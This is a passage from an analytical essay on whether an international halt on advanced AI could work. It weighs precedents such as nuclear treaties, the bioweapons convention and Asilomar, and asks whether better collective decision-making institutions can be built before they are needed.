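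Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but nine have them today. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made in large, specialised plants, and international inspectors check many of those plants. On Jim Rutt's podcast, Soares compared a treaty on superintelligence to limits on uranium enrichment. Rutt tentatively thought the treaty would be a mistake.

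AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. Breaches of a compute cap might also become easier to hide, as uranium enrichment did with the move to centrifuges, which use about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older method did and helped Pakistan build a bomb. But enriched uranium never had the wide commercial use that AI chips have. The countries that already had nuclear weapons also kept them. If a treaty similarly let the leaders in AI keep their lead, they would agree to it more readily, but other countries would be harder to persuade.

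The 1972 convention that banned biological weapons had no inspections to enforce it. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop more of the weapons. AI projects would be harder to hide than that programme while they needed huge data centres, but about as easy to hide once they no longer did.

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, met the following year at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, and went back to work. This is good evidence that scientists can voluntarily pause research for about a year. However, they were a small community with no big industry behind them yet, and they never meant to give up the technology.

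Countries have also held back from cloning people, and a Chinese court imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies born in 2018. But few people wanted cloning or gene-edited babies, so these cases are weak evidence about whether countries would hold back from a technology with more than a billion users.

Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, so voters can evidently make a government abandon a useful technology that frightens them. But other countries kept building reactors, and Germany lost little except the electricity. A country that gave up AI while others kept developing it might lose much more.

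No precedent for a halt involves a technology that earns large private profits, has military value and needs fewer inputs every year. A halt has its best chance in the next few years, while frontier AI still depends on chips that a few companies make.

### Does the plan need what it is meant to create?

To redirect hundreds of billions of dollars from advanced AI to collective reasoning, voters would have to weigh a distant danger against products they use every day, and rival governments would have to trust each other's promises. Both require very good collective judgement, which the money is supposed to produce. A society that needs the new institutions may therefore be unable to decide to fund them.

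If the objection means that people can never build institutions wiser than the ones they have, history contradicts it. People built courts, scientific journals and central banks without having those to guide them. A halt also might not need much general wisdom. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither had become much better at reasoning in that time, but they had frightened each other. Aguirre says that political will is what is missing, and expects that if it comes in time, it will come from people realising what AI companies are doing. Waiting for a fright is risky, though, because the first one might be too severe to learn from.

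The other reply is to start small, since a foundation can pay for a forecasting platform, and a city can hold an assembly, without anyone's permission and without halting AI. Noema's essay describes past reforms as beginning with a core alliance that showed results early and drew others in. If a city's assembly produced a better flood plan, other cities would have a reason to hold their own assemblies, and voters would have some evidence that they were worth more funding.

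Small steps avoid the circularity for anyone who wants to build both, and perhaps for those who want a modest shift of funds, but supporters of a halt still need large and rival governments to act together. Small steps are also slow. The essay admits that funders have to be patient, because results take a long time to build on one another. They are easy to reverse, too. Coefficient Giving, for example, closed its Forecasting Fund less than two years after the Metaculus grant.
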